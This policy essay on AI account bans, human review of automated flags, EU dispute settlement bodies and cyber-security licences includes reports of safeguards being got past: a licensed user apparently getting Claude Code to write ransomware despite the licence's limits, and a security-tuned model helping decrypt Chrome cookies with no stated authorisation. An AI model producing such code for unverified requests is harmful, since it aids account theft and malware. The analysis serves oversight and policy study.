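On paper, Uber's procedure was stronger than anything Anthropic or OpenAI promises before a ban. Two reviewers had to agree, and internal rules required them to look beyond the software's output. The court found that Uber had failed to explain what the reviewers contributed, not that they had approved flags without reading them. A provider that wants to rely on human review would therefore be wise to record what its reviewers examined, what the user told them and the reasons for their decision.

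The interview matters because it lets a reviewer learn facts missing from the file, but it doesn't prove that Uber's staff listened. The court also took into account that the risk team worked in Kraków. Distance seems a weak reason for doubt, since a reviewer can telephone a driver as easily from Poland as from Amsterdam.

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the ruling, Metikoš (2023) writes that European guidelines already required anyone who intervenes to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the drivers' right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, since an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person decides. This limit encourages companies to add a person for legal protection, whether or not that person improves anything. Green describes the same incentive in laws that restrict only "solely"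 automated decisions.

Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, records that Uber was penalised €584,000 in October 2023 for not complying with that year's ruling. In August 2026, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and to temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. A news report carried by Euronext says the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. The fine is much larger than the earlier penalty but less useful for defining meaningful review, because the regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", while the 2023 ruling concerned decisions in which people were involved but may have made no difference.

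### Do people correct a machine's mistakes?

A company can give reviewers evidence, authority and time by changing its procedures. Independent judgement is harder to ensure because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated results and discount information that contradicts them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes a strict way to measure this bias by counting how often someone first gives the right answer and then abandons it for the machine's wrong one. This excludes cases where the person would have been wrong anyway.

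In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used a similar design. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify military targets. Each cadet gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. The cadets were better than the public at judging how far to trust the algorithm.

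Training may explain the gap, but people who choose a military academy may already differ from others, and the researchers say they cannot prove the cause. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen a classifier get 200 cases right may therefore be less likely to notice an error in the next one.

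The work involved in correcting a mistake can also affect whether a reviewer corrects it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they were told came from AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A company could easily build the same obstacle into its appeals. If a reviewer can uphold a ban with one click but has to write a justification and find a supervisor to lift it, some wrong bans will probably stay in place just because lifting them takes more work.

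The European Commission's research centre ran the largest experiment on professionals, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

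The researchers divided the professionals into three groups of similar size. The first decided alone, the second got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third got advice from an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but this group was still as likely as the second to follow its AI's advice.

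A conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues puts the likelihood of following the AI's advice at 55% for both the fair and the discriminatory AI. If this figure measures simple agreement, it is barely above the 50% expected from choosing between two applicants at random. The professionals therefore did not defer much to the AI, but they overrode good advice about as often as bad advice, so their discretion did not protect against the discriminatory AI.

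In later interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted better guidance on when to override the AI. Both comments are relevant to appeals, where the reviewer usually works for the company that imposed the ban.

Other studies are more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of those nine had recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had little knowledge of the subject and good reason to hurry. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks suited to their work. When experts doing realistic tasks did show bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. An experienced fraud investigator might therefore review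 appeals well, but a reviewer with a quota of 500 a day would be working in conditions more like those on Mechanical Turk.

### Why overruling a machine can make things worse

Even a reviewer who resists automation bias may not improve the decisions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of oversight, imagines a medical AI that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If the diagnosis is a simple yes or no and their mistakes are unrelated, a doctor and the AI will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases:

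- in 18 cases, the AI is right and the doctor is wrong (0.9 × 0.2)
- in 8 cases, the doctor is right and the AI is wrong (0.8 × 0.1)

A doctor who overrules the AI whenever they disagree will therefore be wrong in more than two-thirds of those cases. To do better, the doctor has to know which eight cases to contest.

Green argues that people are generally bad at overseeing algorithms. Police in London thought that matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which kept more people in jail. There are exceptions, such as the staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania who overrode many of their system's errors.

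Green also objects that requiring human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. The agency keeps using it, and when something goes wrong, the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake gets blamed. Green wants agencies to justify the algorithm in writing before they adopt it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. An AI provider could apply part of this idea on its own by testing its reviewers before relying on them to correct a classifier.

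One such test would measure anchoring directly. The provider gives the same files to two groups of reviewers and tells only one group that the system recommended a ban. If 70% of the reviewers who were told would ban the user, compared with 50% of those who weren't, knowing about the recommendation raised the ban rate by 20 percentage points.

A provider could also reduce anchoring by showing reviewers the AI's score last. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely on an AI less when they have to decide before they see its recommendation. In an appeal, the reviewer might read the flagged messages and the user's explanation, then write down a provisional answer before seeing the score. Showing reviewers an explanation of the AI's reasoning is riskier, because it can increase their reliance on the AI unless they can easily check the explanation. For example, a reviewer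 can check "This paragraph of the CV triggered the flag" much more easily than a list of 40 statistical signals.

### From loans and jobs to account bans

None of these experiments tested people who review account bans, and the most important difference is what the reviewer knows. In the hiring and lending experiment, the researchers deliberately gave people the same information about applicants that the AI had. In an appeal, the reviewer can get information the classifier never had, such as the hospital's confirmation that it ordered a security test. In-Mind's doctor would also do much better with a blood test that the AI had not seen.

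The results therefore apply most directly to a reviewer who rereads the original file, and are much weaker evidence against one who receives new facts and checks them. Green is sceptical even of review after the decision, partly because the injured person has to ask for it and many people lack the knowledge or means to do so. This is a good reason not to rely on appeals to find every mistake, but it does not show that a reviewer will ignore a police report or a contract.

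Lending decisions also differ from ban reviews because a lender has to predict whether someone will repay, while a reviewer mostly has to establish what happened and whether it broke a rule. Several of the studies that found automation bias used predictions, which may have made the bias worse because predictions are harder to check. Reviewers of suspected hacks might do better than the experiments suggest, since login records often show whether the account was hacked. Where a ban rests on a guess about what the user intends to do, the lending results probably apply quite well.

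Incentives may instead push reviewers toward upholding bans. A reviewer who restores a fraudster's account may have to explain that decision when the fraud resumes, but a wrongly banned user whose appeal fails usually just leaves. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. Upholding an existing ban can feel like inaction. The American judges may have faced a similar imbalance, since a released defendant who commits another crime is far more visible than a detained one who would not have committed one.

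### Whether review seems fair

People tend to see decisions by algorithms as less fair and less trustworthy than decisions by humans, according to studies that Green cites. Even so, adding a human reviewer may not make a decision seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the chance to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. Perhaps this is because someone who silently checks a result gives the user no chance to respond.

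*Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reports a similar benefit from an experiment by Lee and others, in which a group allocated something among its members. Participants thought the outcome was fairer if they could correct or appeal it. They had some control over the result, unlike participants in the earlier experiment by Vaccaro and others, where no appeal design seemed fairer than another. People may therefore value an appeal mainly because it might change the result.

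*Fair and Responsible AI* cites research showing that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it. It also describes a study by Myers West in which social media users complained of unclear instructions, unanswered appeals and no access to a person. These users wanted a person to talk to, which is different from having a person check a decision in the background, so their complaints don't necessarily conflict with the finding on human oversight.

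A provider should not judge its reviewers' work by perceived fairness, because some users might be satisfied by a polite reply signed with a first name, even if nobody had opened the file.

### How many reviewers it would take

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions on how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions. Many called for human review, but only a few mentioned that it costs money, takes time and may be impossible to provide at scale.

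The number of appeals is manageable. Anthropic received 398,000 in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. If a review takes ten minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day on cases, one person can review 36 appeals a day. Anthropic would then need about 61 reviewers on duty every day, including weekends. If each works five days a week, it would need to employ about 85 people, before allowing for holidays. This is slightly more than the earlier estimate of 75 because it leaves time in each working day for breaks, training and meetings.

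Reviewing all 11.4 million bans would take about 1,750 reviewers a day. The table shows how much depends on the time per case.

| Time per case | Reviewers a day for all appeals | Reviewers a day for all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 | 87 |
| 1 minute | 6 | 175 |
| 10 minutes | 61 | 1,750 |
| 30 minutes | 183 | 5,250 |

Three people could look at every appeal if they spent 30 seconds on each. A provider's promise that a person reviews all appeals therefore means little unless the provider also publishes the number of reviewers or the typical time per case.

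If reviewing cost $40 an hour, a ten-minute review would cost about $7. At that rate, Anthropic would have paid about $2.7 million to review six months of appeals, and about $76 million to review every ban. Much of the $76 million would be spent reviewing accounts that spammers had opened in bulk and would not miss. Anthropic could compromise by reviewing bans before they take effect only for established or paying users. If these users made up one ban in 20, which is only a guess, this would take about 88 reviewers a day.

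Sudden growth is a bigger problem than the average workload. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, and eight reviewers working each day could have spent ten minutes on each one. Appeals then rose so sharply that the same eight would have had only about 80 seconds for each in the following six months. A review that met all four conditions in December could have become a formality by spring without any change in the company's rules.

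### When a refusal is final

A company can limit the workload by making decisions final. If everyone whose appeal Anthropic did not grant in the first half of 2026 had appealed again, Anthropic would have needed about 55 extra reviewers a day. Final decisions also stop persistent spammers from taking up time that other users need. But a company may learn after a refusal that it made a mistake.

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a third-party copy of the company's status updates, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and announced about two hours later that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It was still finding more affected users that evening. By the next morning, it said it had restored access to the wrongly suspended users.

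In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, Madbaron (2026) describes staying banned after an early appeal while OpenAI restored other users' accounts. Madbaron, who lives in the Baltics, was awake before most users in the United States and appealed immediately. OpenAI replied automatically that it had reviewed the account and that its decision stood. According to Madbaron, OpenAI later told everyone to wait and restored the accounts of people who had not appealed, but people whose appeals it had already refused stayed banned. Madbaron also quotes a support message in which OpenAI expressed sympathy, "especially if your appeal was reviewed before a broader fix was in place", but said that staff could not override a final decision or review it again.

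OpenAI's staff gave a different account in the same thread. They first suggested that Madbaron's case probably needed individual review. After receiving a case number, they wrote that OpenAI had banned the account a day before the mass suspensions and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually.

Madbaron's post gives this some support. Madbaron wrote that the mass ban happened "probably on Thursday", but 5 June was a Friday, so Madbaron may have been remembering an earlier, separate ban. The staff were also imprecise about dates, placing the mass suspensions on 5 July. The same fault could have caused a ban a day earlier if it began before OpenAI noticed it, but neither the thread nor the status updates contain evidence that it did. OpenAI did not state publicly what Madbaron had done wrong or what the manual review involved.

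The thread therefore does not show that people lost their accounts because they appealed early. Both sides agree that OpenAI's support staff cannot reverse a final decision on an appeal or start a second review.

Another user, rvarella, reports in *Account Deactivated* receiving a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection. OpenAI's staff suggested appealing again, but rvarella replied that the system would not allow it. Staff then wrote that the appropriate team had reviewed the account and that the outcome was unchanged. They directed rvarella to a privacy portal to request a copy of the data. The date matches that of the fault, but OpenAI may also have banned people for other reasons that day, so this case does not show that anyone banned because of the fault was not reinstated.

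The risk Madbaron described remains for any provider with such a rule. Suppose a software fault closes 1,000 accounts and 50 of the owners appeal within the hour. Reviewers who don't yet know about the fault reject 45 of them. If the company later restores only accounts without a final decision, those 45 people lose their accounts because they appealed promptly, as instructed. To prevent this, the company has to identify everyone the fault affected and restore their accounts, even if it has already rejected their appeals. It can still refuse repeated appeals from a user who makes the same argument each time.

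## Review by a body outside the company

Once a company has rejected a user's final appeal, the user needs someone outside the company to review the case. An outside reviewer has no earlier decision to defend and doesn't have to answer to a manager if a restored account turns out to belong to a fraudster. The reviewer's independence depends on who pays for the review, who appoints the reviewers, who controls the evidence, and whether the company has to obey the ruling.

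A review body may have independence, access to the evidence or the power to overturn a ban without having all three. If a charity pays a panel of retired judges to hear appeals but the company chooses which documents they see, the judges are free to disagree with the company but may never see the message that would make them disagree. Another panel might see everything and reach the right answer, but if it can only give advice, the user may stay banned.

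### How the EU's dispute bodies work

The Digital Services Act lets users in the EU take a platform's moderation decision to an out-of-court dispute settlement body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* sets out most of the procedure:

1. An organisation applies for certification to the regulator in its own country. It must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, have relevant expertise, and pay its members the same whoever wins. Certification lasts up to five years, and the regulator can revoke it.
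2. A user chooses any certified body that covers the platform and the language, even one in another EU country, and files the dispute online.
3. The body asks the platform for the disputed content and the reasons for its decision. The platform must engage in good faith.
4. The body rules for one side. Neither has to accept the result, and the user can still go to court.

Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*, counted 11 out-of-court dispute bodies in September 2026. All were free for users, and the platform paid whether it won or lost, so it couldn't withhold a fee to punish a body for an unwelcome ruling. But the platform controls most of the evidence and can ignore the ruling.

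Meta created and funded its Oversight Board voluntarily and helped choose its first members, but promised to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board picks a small number of cases, whereas a dispute body takes any within its scope. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, started with a grant from the trust that administers the Board, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, was the Board's founding director.

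### What Appeals Centre Europe could examine

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 records more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The centre made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. It examined the content in 2,907 of them and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714, or 59%. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform sent nothing the centre could use, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Users won 88% of all decisions, but most of those wins were defaults, which don't show whether the platform had been wrong.

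The 59% figure is also a poor guide to mistaken bans, because about three-quarters of the cases the centre examined were requests to remove another person's post. Three campaigning organisations submitted more than 1,000 of these. The table separates removal requests from cases in which users wanted their own posts restored.

| Platform | Removed posts examined | Overturned | Posts left up examined | Overturned |
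|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 341 | 55% | 599 | 55% |
| Instagram | 167 | 47% | 770 | 71% |
| TikTok | 83 | 49% | 564 | 63% |
| YouTube | none listed | – | 227 | 53% |

Suspended accounts were the centre's largest category and its biggest failure. Users sent more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, but only about 5,000 fell within the centre's scope. By the end of March 2026, the centre had been able to examine the content and rule in fewer than 150 cases, less than 3% of those eligible. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases.

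When the centre did receive the evidence, it could review the platform's decision. A user in the Netherlands contested a TikTok ban for promoting violence. TikTok sent the post, which praised throwing a brick into someone's flat, and the centre upheld the ban. A Romanian user had lost an account over alleged hate speech, but the centre read the post and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed the centre's recommendation.

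Without the post, the centre could not have told these two users apart. In many cases, platforms said they couldn't find the content or sent only the short description on the user's profile. A default ruling makes sense when a party withholds evidence, as long as the ruling has consequences. Here the platform can ignore the ruling, so it has little to lose by withholding evidence.

Making default rulings binding could also benefit people whom platforms had banned correctly. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it examined. If the suspensions it decided by default were similar, about two-thirds of those rulings favoured people who had been banned correctly. Platforms may have sent an unusual selection of cases for examination, so the true share could be quite different, and the centre has no way to find out.

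Some users don't get even a default ruling, because Appeals Centre Europe excludes disputes over hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material. Madison Archer, Athenia Rodney and Lucia, who all lost accounts over alleged child exploitation, would probably have had to find another body even if they had lived in the EU.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives the centre's latest figures, which cover October 2025 to September 2026 and overlap with the earlier ones by six months. The centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could examine. This does not necessarily mean that platforms became less accurate, because the mix of cases also changed. Fraud and scams became the largest category from April, and the centre had previously overturned 80% of decisions to leave such posts up. Meta was sharing somewhat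 more evidence about suspensions, but the centre still described suspensions as a problem on every platform.

### Why platforms withhold evidence

The centre received no content from YouTube in its first ten months, to August 2025, and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube replied that the centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing users' data, Columbia Gorge News reported. The two then signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first items. But the centre received only two of the more than 850 items it requested from Google, YouTube's owner, in the year to September 2026, so the lack of an agreement was not the only obstacle.

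Privacy is still a real concern. CCIA's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), a technology industry paper, argues that the law leaves "good faith" undefined, while data protection law requires companies to share no more personal data than necessary. A disputed comment may appear in a thread full of other people's remarks. In the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), the dispute bodies reply that the duty to cooperate already gives platforms a legal basis for sharing what a case requires. They have asked regulators to confirm this. The platforms' argument is weakest when the material is the user's own post and the user has asked for the review.

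Platforms also refuse cases by saying that they punished "behaviour", not content. The dispute bodies say this has excluded thousands of cases. They accept the distinction when a user spreads malware or logs in from a blocked device, but not when a platform suspends a user after several offending posts, because each penalty rests on something the user wrote. In the sample refusals they reproduce, the platform mentions no specific post or evidence, so the body cannot check which kind of case it has.

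### What other bodies found

According to the European Commission, the bodies together reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases, but the Commission does not say how many of those were default rulings.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares reports from five bodies. Two of the writers work for User Rights in Berlin, one of the five, so they have an interest in the system's success. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of the cases it reviewed on substance. Among disputes over restricted content where it needed the platform to send the material, it decided 66% on the basis that information was missing, almost always in the user's favour.

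Users who went to User Rights got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and less than 7% against Meta's platforms. Some of these users won without a ruling, because User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision. This step settled 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases. It may help a banned user more than a ruling two months later.

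### Awareness, leniency and cost

Few people use these bodies. Appeals Centre Europe has received about 65,000 disputes since November 2024, roughly one for every 2,500 decisions that EU users had appealed to the platforms by early 2026. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) called dispute bodies "Europe’s best-kept secret". Platforms are partly responsible. According to the ODS Network, one mentions the option only behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". But eligible disputes at the centre rose ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026, which suggests that people will use such a service once they hear of it.

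The objection that the rulings are not binding is harder to answer. EU lawmakers made them advisory after experts warned that binding ones could privatise the work of the courts. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that the rulings still push platforms to reconsider, and that they reveal recurring mistakes. They can reveal mistakes even when platforms don't follow them, but that does little for someone who wants an account back. After more than 1,000 rulings on disputes from the three campaigning organisations, the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

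Critics also worry that users will choose the most lenient body. Because the platform pays for each dispute, a body with a reputation for siding with users could attract more cases and earn more. The published rates don't show whether this happens. User Rights ruled against the platform in 72.1% of the cases it reviewed on substance, compared with 59% at Appeals Centre Europe, but the centre's latest figure is 74%, and the two handle different languages and disputes. The centre also upheld about 65% of the suspensions it examined, which suggests it isn't trying to attract banned users. Regulators could test for leniency by giving every body the same 200 files and comparing the results.

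Google, Meta, TikTok and other companies have warned of abuse and rising costs, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). Sullivan and colleagues, who work with an industry partnership that represents platforms, trace the problem to fees. They describe a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which outside review made a provider's decisions more accurate. The rulings were binding and users paid a fee, refunded only if they won, but Europe's system now has neither feature. The law allows a nominal fee, but users can choose a free body instead, and Hungary's body dropped its charge of about €10 in March 2026.

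A €10 fee, refunded to users who win, would cost a user with a 60% chance of winning €4 on average, and one with a 5% chance €9.50. It would discourage some people with hopeless cases, but also some who are short of money or unsure of their rights. It would do nothing about missing evidence. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* announces an external study that lists fees as one of five problem areas, alongside eligibility, information exchange, publicity and the implementation of rulings.

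### What a reviewer of AI bans would have to see

Whether these bodies may hear disputes about AI chat services is a separate legal question, but any outside reviewer would need more evidence than they ask for now. To review a suspension, Appeals Centre Europe requests the last post that broke the rules, whereas AI providers base bans more on patterns than on single messages. The reviewer would need the rule, the flagged messages with enough of the surrounding conversation to understand them, and whatever the user said in the appeal. If the provider relied on summaries of conversations, the reviewer should also be able to compare them with the originals, since the mistake could be in a summary.

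The body would also need a broader remit. The EU bodies accept that they cannot review bans for spreading malware or logging in from a blocked device. AI providers ban people on similar grounds, such as seeking help with malware or opening an account from an unsupported country.

Conversations with an AI are more private than most social media posts. A user can agree to let a reviewer read about their illness, but a lawyer who pasted in a client's file cannot waive the client's privacy. The provider could black out names and share the flagged passages first. The reviewer needs the power to ask for more, and neither side should decide alone what else to include, because a fraudster would leave out the incriminating messages and a provider might leave out the context that excuses them.

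Disclosing detection methods raises a different difficulty. Google told European data protection regulators in its *Response to the EDPB on the draft Guidelines 03/2025* (2025) that exposing how moderation works would help bad actors exploit it. Google was objecting to what companies might have to tell users, and the argument is much weaker against a reviewer sworn to secrecy.

Reviewers often would not need to know how the provider detected a suspected violation. But if software has linked an account to a fraud ring, the link is the evidence, so the reviewer would have to see it and know how often such links are wrong. The provider could show the reviewer this material on its own computers, without handing over a copy. For bans over biological weapons, the messages themselves might be dangerous, so the body would need reviewers with both scientific training and security clearance.

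An outside body cannot properly review a decision if the evidence no longer exists. The ODS Network wants platforms to keep the relevant material for at least 360 days after a permanent suspension. An AI provider that normally deletes a banned user's conversations sooner would need to exempt the disputed ones from deletion.

The number of cases would also have to stay small. Anthropic left about 356,000 appealed bans in place in the first half of 2026. If 1% of those bans had gone to an outside body, it would have received about 3,560 cases in six months, more than Appeals Centre Europe reviewed with access to the evidence in a year.

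## Expanded licences: permission for work that is blocked by default

Even a binding ruling from an outside reviewer would help the hospital's security tester only with the decision under review. An expanded licence would cover the tester's future work as well.

A provider decides an appeal under the rule that applied at the time. A user who requests an expanded licence is asking the provider to apply a different rule to them from now on, and doesn't have to show that anyone made a mistake.

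In the earlier example, 900 security testers and 100 attackers send a chatbot the same request for an exploit, so no classifier can distinguish them by the text. A provider that has checked people beforehand can decide based on the account instead. Suppose it approves 700 of the testers and, by mistake, two attackers. No classifier setting could help that many testers while helping so few attackers. But the provider still blocks 200 honest testers, some of whom may never have applied, and the two attackers now have standing permission.

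A licence helps with some mistakes and not with others:

| What went wrong | Would a licence help? |
|---|---|
| A block on work that is acceptable only with the right identity or authorisation | Yes, if the user qualifies |
| Deliberate overblocking of a whole subject | Yes, if the provider offers a licence for that subject |
| A false positive in work that everyone may do | Sometimes, but the user should not need one |
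| A block on work the licence already covers | No, the user has to report the block |
| A ban based on a stolen account or a wrong location | No, the user has to appeal |
| A software fault | No, engineers have to fix it |

Providers sometimes offer a licence as the remedy for a false positive. An early application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, invited applications from anyone whose work was blocked and who believed that work was legitimate. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Claude Code returned an error message with a link to the licence application, and Anthropic approved Helton a few days later. The licence worked for Helton, who had security work to describe. A web developer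 who asked the same question out of curiosity, or the recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account over candidates' CVs, would have had nothing to put on the form.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic deliberately blocks most security work on its general models. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the skills needed to find and fix a flaw also help someone exploit it. The company started the program in April 2026 with a single level of access and replaced it with three tiers on 6 October. The table is based on Anthropic's current help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Red teaming means simulating an attack to test an organisation's defences.

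| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| People covered | No default limit, but an individual's licence covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
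| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant needs a paid plan, or an account with a cloud company that sells Claude, and applies either as an individual or as a business. An organisation applies once, through an owner or administrator, and approval doesn't carry over to its other accounts.
2. Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.
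3. The applicant describes the security work. An organisation also has to attest to certain security measures, from multi-factor login for Defense Access to background checks and company-controlled devices for Red Team Access.
4. Applicants for the two higher tiers send further evidence of what they do.
5. Anthropic emails a decision or asks for more information. If an organisation qualifies for a lower tier, it can use that while Anthropic considers the rest.
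6. On most business products, an administrator then has to switch the licence on for particular people. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, every workspace loses access until the number comes down, so adding a 76th person to Red Team Access would interrupt the work of the other 75.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A testing firm needs only one strong proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supplies a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently,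 and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

In-house and government red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic does not say that it checks each approval, so the licence doesn't fully establish that a given test is authorised. It relies on a judgement that the organisation can be trusted to have permission, instead of a check on each job.

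Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The rest of the usage policy also applies. Helton's experience raises doubts about how well Anthropic enforced such limits at first. The approval email ruled out ransomware, but Helton published a screenshot of Claude Code apparently writing some, and called the verification process not "exactly robust". That was one user's test of Opus 4.7 in April, and there have been several new models and one redesign since.

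The access available to the hospital's tester depends on whether they freelance or work for a firm. A freelancer can apply only for Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing or writing exploits, even with the hospital's clear permission. The hospital can't apply instead, because Anthropic wants the outside testing firm to apply. A firm needs Red Team Access and then a separate approval for work on customers' systems, which takes about another week. If Anthropic met its target times for both approvals, the tester could start after about three weeks. That wait is manageable for a firm that tests hospitals all year, but too long for one that has just won its first contract and must start within days.

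### Monitoring as a condition

Licence holders get fewer automatic blocks in exchange for letting Anthropic monitor them more closely, as the French trade publication LeMagIT describes in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). Everyone enrolled must let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic says the default retention period for the Mythos models is 30 days.

Human review of automated safety flags is also a default condition of the licence. Anthropic mentions this only in an answer about Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses rent AI models. Bedrock doesn't yet support such review, so most of its customers cannot join the program. The exceptions are organisations that Anthropic has already exempted from data retention.

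Unlike the review a banned user asks for, this one is meant to catch misuse by people whom the software no longer stops, and a licence holder cannot demand it or add to the file beforehand. It could still protect licence holders, because a reviewer who finds exploit code on an approved testing firm's account has a possible innocent explanation, which a classifier with only the code would lack.

The loss of privacy matters to a testing firm because its conversations with Claude may amount to a list of a client's unrepaired weaknesses, and some clients will not want a copy on anyone else's servers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store this data in cloud systems they control, under the same scheme that sends safety flags to a customer's own reviewers.

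Anthropic can "review, narrow, or withdraw" the licence at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. The requirement of a violation formally limits this power, but Anthropic alone decides whether one has occurred, and the page sets out no procedure for contesting a withdrawal. Withdrawing a licence is a new enforcement decision, and a mistaken withdrawal could stop a whole team's work.

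### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, red teaming and writing exploits, and gives access to models that OpenAI has specially trained for security.

The difference between them is larger than the names suggest. For OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, the company measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

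| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with default safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because it relaxes only the safety system around the model, not the refusals trained into the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore still declined nearly everything. To change that, OpenAI had to train another model. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had built for approved security professionals, refused more than two in five requests, and researchers complained.

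Blue may still be useful despite the 2.0% figure, because OpenAI chose requests that are mostly outside Blue's purpose. Someone who analyses malware might notice a large improvement that this test wouldn't measure. The test also counts a response as compliant even if its code doesn't work. But a penetration tester who obtained Blue because they expected a licence for security work to cover their job would have found that the model still refused almost every advanced request.

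One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts the cookies in a Chrome browser. Cookies can let someone into another person's accounts without a password, so thieves want such a program as much as testers do. The request, as OpenAI prints it, contains nothing about permission. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, while the other three configurations refused. Once a Red customer has its licence, the model may therefore help it break into a computer even if the request doesn't say whose computer it is. Safety then depends heavily on whether OpenAI approved the right customers and notices when one misbehaves.

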